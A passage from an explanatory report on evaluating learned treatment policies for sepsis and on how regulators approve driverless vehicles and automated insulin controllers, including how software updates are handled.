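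The improvement is modest, since the retrained policy still recommended 88 dangerous decisions for every 100 the doctors made. The 30-point penalty is small compared with the 200-point difference between survival and death. A separate rule, like the monitors that override a learned driver, would bring the count to zero if it blocked all four kinds of dangerous decision.

Such a rule would sometimes be wrong, however, so it helps if a clinician can overrule the advice. Doctors may deliberately keep blood pressure high after certain brain haemorrhages, and some patients with untreated low pressure were probably at the end of life. Doctors made the first of the four decisions in 54% of the cases where it was possible, which suggests that the definition includes some reasonable choices.

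Festor and colleagues report an estimated value of 90 for the retrained policy, 99.5 for the original and 0 for the doctors. If the scale still ends at 100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost nobody dies of sepsis under that policy. The middle half of the original policy's 2,000 bootstrap results ran from 99.5 to 99.5, as one would expect if a few surviving patients carried nearly all the weight.

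### When to start vasopressin

In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low, and doctors usually give the vasopressor norepinephrine first. They may then add a second vasopressor, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established when to do so. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to learn a rule for deciding every hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested the rule on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

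| In the 227 other hospitals | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median start after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The rule scored 31 points higher than the doctors in the external data when evaluated by weighted importance sampling (95% interval 15 to 52). Among the 628 California patients, the difference was 15 points, but the interval was too wide to show which was better (−48 to 129). In a separate analysis of the external data, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors acted as the rule recommends (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

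Validation in so many hospitals makes it unlikely that the rule merely learned one hospital's habits. But all the data sets have an overlap problem, because doctors often treated patients differently from what the rule recommends. The rule would have given vasopressin to at least 5,698 patients who never received it, more than half of the total. When the rule recommended the drug and doctors did give it, they started it in the recommended hour in only 14% of cases.

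Unrecorded factors are the bigger concern. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors had removed it, for example by draining an abscess. Kalimouttou and colleagues therefore calculated an E-value, which measures how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the whole result. For a common outcome such as death in septic shock, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the ratio of risks, here 0.90. Its inverse, r, is 1.11, and the E-value is

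r + √(r × (r − 1)) = 1.11 + 0.35 = 1.46.

A factor that made both following the rule and surviving about 46% more likely could therefore account for the entire benefit. The same formula applied to the weaker end of the interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a factor that made both about 27% more likely would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. Prompt treatment of the infection could plausibly have such an effect, since an attentive team may both treat the infection and follow the rule early.

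The result was no longer significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. However, they found no spurious associations in two checks designed to reveal them.

Clinicians have read the study cautiously. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin in sepsis did not show a significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this rule, but they make a large benefit less likely. Rimawi's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (2025) attributes differences in survival to how sick patients are when they start vasopressin, rather than to the exact timing. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better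 than clinicians do.

### What happens when doctors get the advice

Importance sampling estimates what would happen if doctors always followed a policy, but in practice they may change or ignore its advice. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment, studied how the AI Clinician's dose suggestions for 24 patient scenarios affect what intensive-care doctors prescribe.

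Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, also measured whether the decisions improved. Their model compares a patient with the 100 most similar cases on record and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them. On 6,928 patients, importance sampling estimated the model's value at 2.97 points above the doctors' (interval 1.22 to 4.61). The advantage disappeared in complex cases. For example, the model scored 2.98 points below the doctors for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, though the interval included zero.

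The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians written descriptions of six complex cases based on real patients. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Each physician saw one of three kinds of advice, but decided one randomly chosen case without advice.

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
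| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Several options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice improved decisions significantly compared with no advice. The single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077). These results therefore do not clearly show the overall benefit that importance sampling predicted. However, the cases were chosen for their difficulty, and the model's predicted advantage had already disappeared in such cases.

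Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose far better treatments than the model did. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the fluid dose and changing the vasopressor. An estimate of the policy's performance alone would not have included these corrections. It can also leave out harm, since physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid sometimes rejected a good one because it was on the list.

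These were written cases with expert ratings, so the answers did not affect any patient's survival. No published randomised trial appears to have tested a learned policy for fluids or vasopressors as advice to doctors treating real sepsis patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for such a trial before anyone uses their rule at the bedside. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, a review of randomised trials by Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), still describes the clinical impact of these systems as uncertain, because most studies concentrate on developing models.

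A trial would need fewer patients than the record studies. It would take about 2,300 patients in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 36%. Random assignment would also balance unrecorded factors between the groups. But if doctors followed only half of the advice and this halved the benefit, the trial would need about four times as many patients.

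## What regulators require before release and after a software change

The sepsis policies are still at the research stage, but driverless taxis and automated insulin pumps are in daily use. Regulators have therefore had to decide what evidence is enough to release a controller and what should happen when its developer changes the software.

### One death in ten million hours

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how manufacturers get approval for fully driverless vehicles in the European Union. They must show that a vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it poses no more overall risk to its occupants and other road users than human-driven vehicles do in similar services and situations.

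The EU rules give only one overall safety figure, in a footnote. Based on EU crash data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars, an "indicative" level of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they show that it leads to no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated parking, but left the footnote unchanged.

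A rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is one death in 10 million hours, or 250 million miles at an average of 25 mph. By the zero-failure test, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours, or 750 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its vehicles meet this rate. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026.

A fixed hourly death rate means more deaths per mile for slow vehicles than for fast ones. At one death per 10 million hours, a shuttle that averages 10 mph would have one death per 100 million miles, close to the US average that RAND used. A vehicle that averages 60 mph on motorways would have one per 600 million miles.

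No manufacturer could collect this evidence before release, and collecting it afterwards would be slow. The EU's current scheme for driverless vehicles limits each type to 1,500 registrations a year. If a manufacturer registered all 1,500 at the start of every year and ran each vehicle ten hours a day, the fleet would take nearly three years to reach 30 million hours. The Commission intends to lift the limit for automated parking first.

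*Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), the Commission's guide for manufacturers and approval authorities, stresses that the footnote is only an example. A manufacturer could instead count injuries, collisions or deaths per trip, or use a qualitative criterion. It also chooses which human-driven service to compare against, such as taxis for a robotaxi or buses for a shuttle, and may use expert judgement where data are missing. This flexibility makes sense for vehicles as different as a parking system and a long-distance truck, but it means that two approved vehicles may have met standards that can't be compared.

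### Binding numbers for single situations

The regulation is much stricter about certain situations. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle has to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the driverless one must avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is longer than

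v / (2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the speed at which the two vehicles approach each other, β is braking of 6 m/s², ρ is a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, and τ is the 0.3 seconds the brakes need to reach full force. The first term is the braking distance, v²/(2β), divided by v. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 seconds. The rule applies in all weather, so a vehicle that cannot brake at 6 m/s² on a wet road has to drive more slowly on that road or avoid it. The rule covers only road users who were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

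Manufacturers must also show that the vehicle adds no risk, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Under this requirement, a low total crash rate could not make up for driving past stopped school buses. The scenarios must include failures of remote support, such as the wrong answer that led a Waymo taxi to pass a school bus in Austin. But comparing the vehicle with human drivers in each scenario requires data on how those drivers perform, and there is almost no such data for school buses.

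### Estimating the risk that remains

Ciuffo and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the remaining risk. The first is to simulate each scenario many times with different speeds, distances and sensor errors, and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. Suppose another car cuts in sharply once every 100 hours, the software crashes in 1 of 100,000 such cases, and 1 in 20 of these crashes kills someone. The risk from cut-ins is then

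0.01 × 0.00001 × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour,

or 5% of the indicative level. Demonstrating that crash rate takes about 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash, which is feasible. The weakness is in the list of scenarios, because a danger that nobody thought of adds nothing to the calculated total.

The second way is to run one software version against complete recordings of earlier drives and compare its estimated crash rate with that of human drivers. The third is to split a dangerous failure into several faults that must happen together, then test each fault separately. Mobileye uses this approach to argue for redundant sensors, and its argument too depends on the faults being independent. Ciuffo and colleagues recommend combining such estimates with qualitative arguments.

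### How a safety case is built

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated operating domain. Its authors divide a broad claim into smaller ones until they can support each with evidence. For example, "the taxi is safe around school buses" could rest on four claims:

- The software recognises a school bus and its signals.
- The taxi waits until the signals are off.
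- A remote worker's mistake cannot release it early.
- The company would notice violations quickly.

An image test could support the first claim, and simulations could support the second, while the third depends on the design. A reviewer can accept the first two claims and reject the third, but could not judge them separately from a single crash rate.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020 and written mainly by Philip Koopman, sets out what a safety case should cover. It requires independent assessment and a set of indicators that show during operation whether the safety argument still holds. For example, if a case assumes fewer than one violation per 1,000 stopped buses and the fleet records three, the company has to revisit the argument even if nobody was hurt. UL 4600 doesn't set an acceptable crash rate or a required number of test miles, so developers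 have to justify their own.

The guidelines Waymo published in 2025 for approving new software combine the collision risk predicted in simulation with separate criteria, such as avoiding collisions that others cause, obeying traffic rules and protecting pedestrians and cyclists. They do not give the thresholds an outsider would need to repeat the decision. The September 2025 update that led taxis to drive past school buses presumably went through this process. If so, either none of the criteria covered that behaviour or the tests missed it.

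### The United Nations rules

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. One is a regulation that binds the countries applying it, such as Japan and the EU members (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The other is a template for countries including the United States, China and Canada, which decide for themselves whether to turn it into law.

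Both texts require a safety case, an audited system for managing safety, and monitoring after release. Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the meeting reports in *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from UNECE, the UN regional commission for Europe that hosts the forum. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also notes that the template sets no single performance figure.

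The binding text, Regulation 185, is not yet in force and cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will not take effect if more than a fifth of them do. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected it to take effect in about a month.

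Under both texts, a vehicle has to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply this standard. They could define a reference driver who, for example, reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², and show that the software avoids every crash this driver would avoid. Or they could specify how a careful driver behaves, for example by slowing down beside a parked bus. A reference driver gives a clear result in an emergency but is little help in judging whether the car was going too fast beforehand. The draft guidance favours neither approach. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

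### Britain, Washington and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same standard. The government must write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer overall. The Act does not specify a crash rate. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

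"Careful and competent" is a stricter standard than the human average in Waymo's comparison, but harder to measure because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive.

The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the general vehicle standards, and NHTSA does not approve driving software before release. It acts afterwards through investigations and recalls, such as those over school buses and closed lanes.

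California requires a permit to deploy driverless cars. To get one, a company has to define the cars' operating domain and certify that, based on its own tests, it considers them safe. In April 2025, the state's motor vehicle department proposed new rules that would require a safety case and, for ordinary cars, at least 50,000 test miles at each stage. Driving that far can show that a company has some experience, but it is weak evidence of safety. Human-driven vehicles have about 3.3 police-reported crashes per million miles, so an average driver would have an 85% chance of covering 50,000 miles without one.

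### The rules for insulin controllers

The FDA must review an automated insulin controller before a company can sell it in the US. When the agency authorised Control-IQ in 2019, it created a category called interoperable automated glycemic controllers, for programs that calculate insulin doses and can work with glucose sensors and pumps from different manufacturers.

The rules for this category require clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic use. The company must also test whether people can use the controller safely, and show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the sensor or pump fails. The FDA can require the company to collect more data after release to look for rare harms. But the rules set no maximum rate for episodes of severe low blood sugar, and they repeatedly require evidence that is "appropriate, as determined by FDA".

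The rules for glucose sensors set numerical limits on error. For example, a company has to show with 95% confidence that more than 99% of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL are within 40% of the true value. If the readings were independent, 299 readings without a larger error would be enough to show this. A sensor that meets this limit could still show 100 mg/dL when the true value is 70 mg/dL in just under 1% of readings, or nearly three times a day at one reading every five minutes. Regulators can set such limits for sensors because each reading can be checked against a blood test, whereas no test gives the one right dose.

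The main trial of Control-IQ is an example of how much clinical evidence this can involve. For six months, 112 people used the system and 56 others used a sensor and pump without it. Nobody in either group had an episode of severe low blood sugar. The 112 users contributed 56 patient-years of data, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate at about one episode per person every 19 years.

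Those 56 patient-years come to about 490,000 hours, a sixtieth of the hours needed to demonstrate the EU's indicative level. However, the trial had a control group, so it could also show that the system improved glucose control. No car regulator requires a randomised comparison.

### Approving changes in advance

When a company changes a cleared controller, it has to decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If so, the company needs a new clearance, unless the change is covered by a predetermined change control plan. The FDA reviews this plan for specific future changes together with the device, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. Congress wrote such plans into law in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-based devices in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

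A plan has three parts, which for an insulin controller might look like this:

1. **The changes:** the company may retrain the dosing network on new data, but may not raise the maximum dose or add new patient groups.
2. **The protocol:** the new network has to spend no more time below 70 mg/dL than the old one over 10,000 simulated days, and no dose may differ from the old network's by more than a set amount.
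3. **The impact assessment:** the company explains what could go wrong, such as worse results in children, and how the tests would reveal it.

If a retrained network fails the protocol, the company cannot release it under the plan. Such plans work best for small, repeated changes whose effects the company can test. Networks that keep learning from each patient, as Kovatchev has proposed, would be harder to cover with such a plan because every patient would end up with a different version. It is unclear whether any cleared insulin controller uses one to change its dosing algorithm.

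### What an old version's record is worth

None of these regimes has a formula for how many miles or patient-days carry over to new software.

| Rules | Overall safety figure | Argument before release | After a software change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, driverless vehicles | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, optional | Safety concept, reviewed by an authority | Version tracking, update controls and yearly reports |
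| UN Regulation 185 | None | Safety case, reviewed by an authority | Continued monitoring and safety management |
| Britain | None | Safety at the level of a careful, competent driver | Company stays responsible for meeting the standard |
| US federal, driving | None | No approval of driving software | No approval, but recalls for defects |
| California | None | Company certifies safety to get a permit | Approval for a wider operating domain |
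| FDA, insulin controllers | None | Clinical data and risk analysis | New clearance for significant changes, unless a plan covers them |

EU rules require vehicles to record which software version was running at each safety-relevant event, and the manufacturer's yearly report must show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment before release. The FDA usually compares a changed controller with one already on the market, so an old trial still counts as evidence to the extent that the two controllers are similar. The Virginia researchers relied on the same reasoning when they trained a network to copy a tested algorithm.

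For cars, a simple bound shows what this reasoning requires. An update can add deaths only when the new version acts differently from the old one, so

new death rate ≤ old death rate + f × c,

where f is how often the versions act differently and c is the chance that the new action leads to a death. Suppose they differ once in 1,000 hours, and the update may add at most 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Then c can be at most 1 in 10,000, and about 30,000 independent cases without a death would demonstrate this.

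If one case occurs per 1,000 hours, finding 30,000 cases in recorded drives takes 30 million hours of recordings, as many hours as the driving it would replace. Assuming an average speed of 25 mph, Waymo's whole driverless record would supply about 11,000 cases. Developers can create more by varying the recorded cases in simulation, but the variants are not independent, and the simulated road users have to react realistically to a car that no longer behaves as it did in the recording.

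Comparing old and new software on recorded drives can reveal faults long before it can certify a failure rate. In recordings made before September 2025, Waymo's taxis would have waited behind stopped school buses. Replaying those scenes could have shown the new software driving off, if someone had picked these cases out from thousands of harmless differences.
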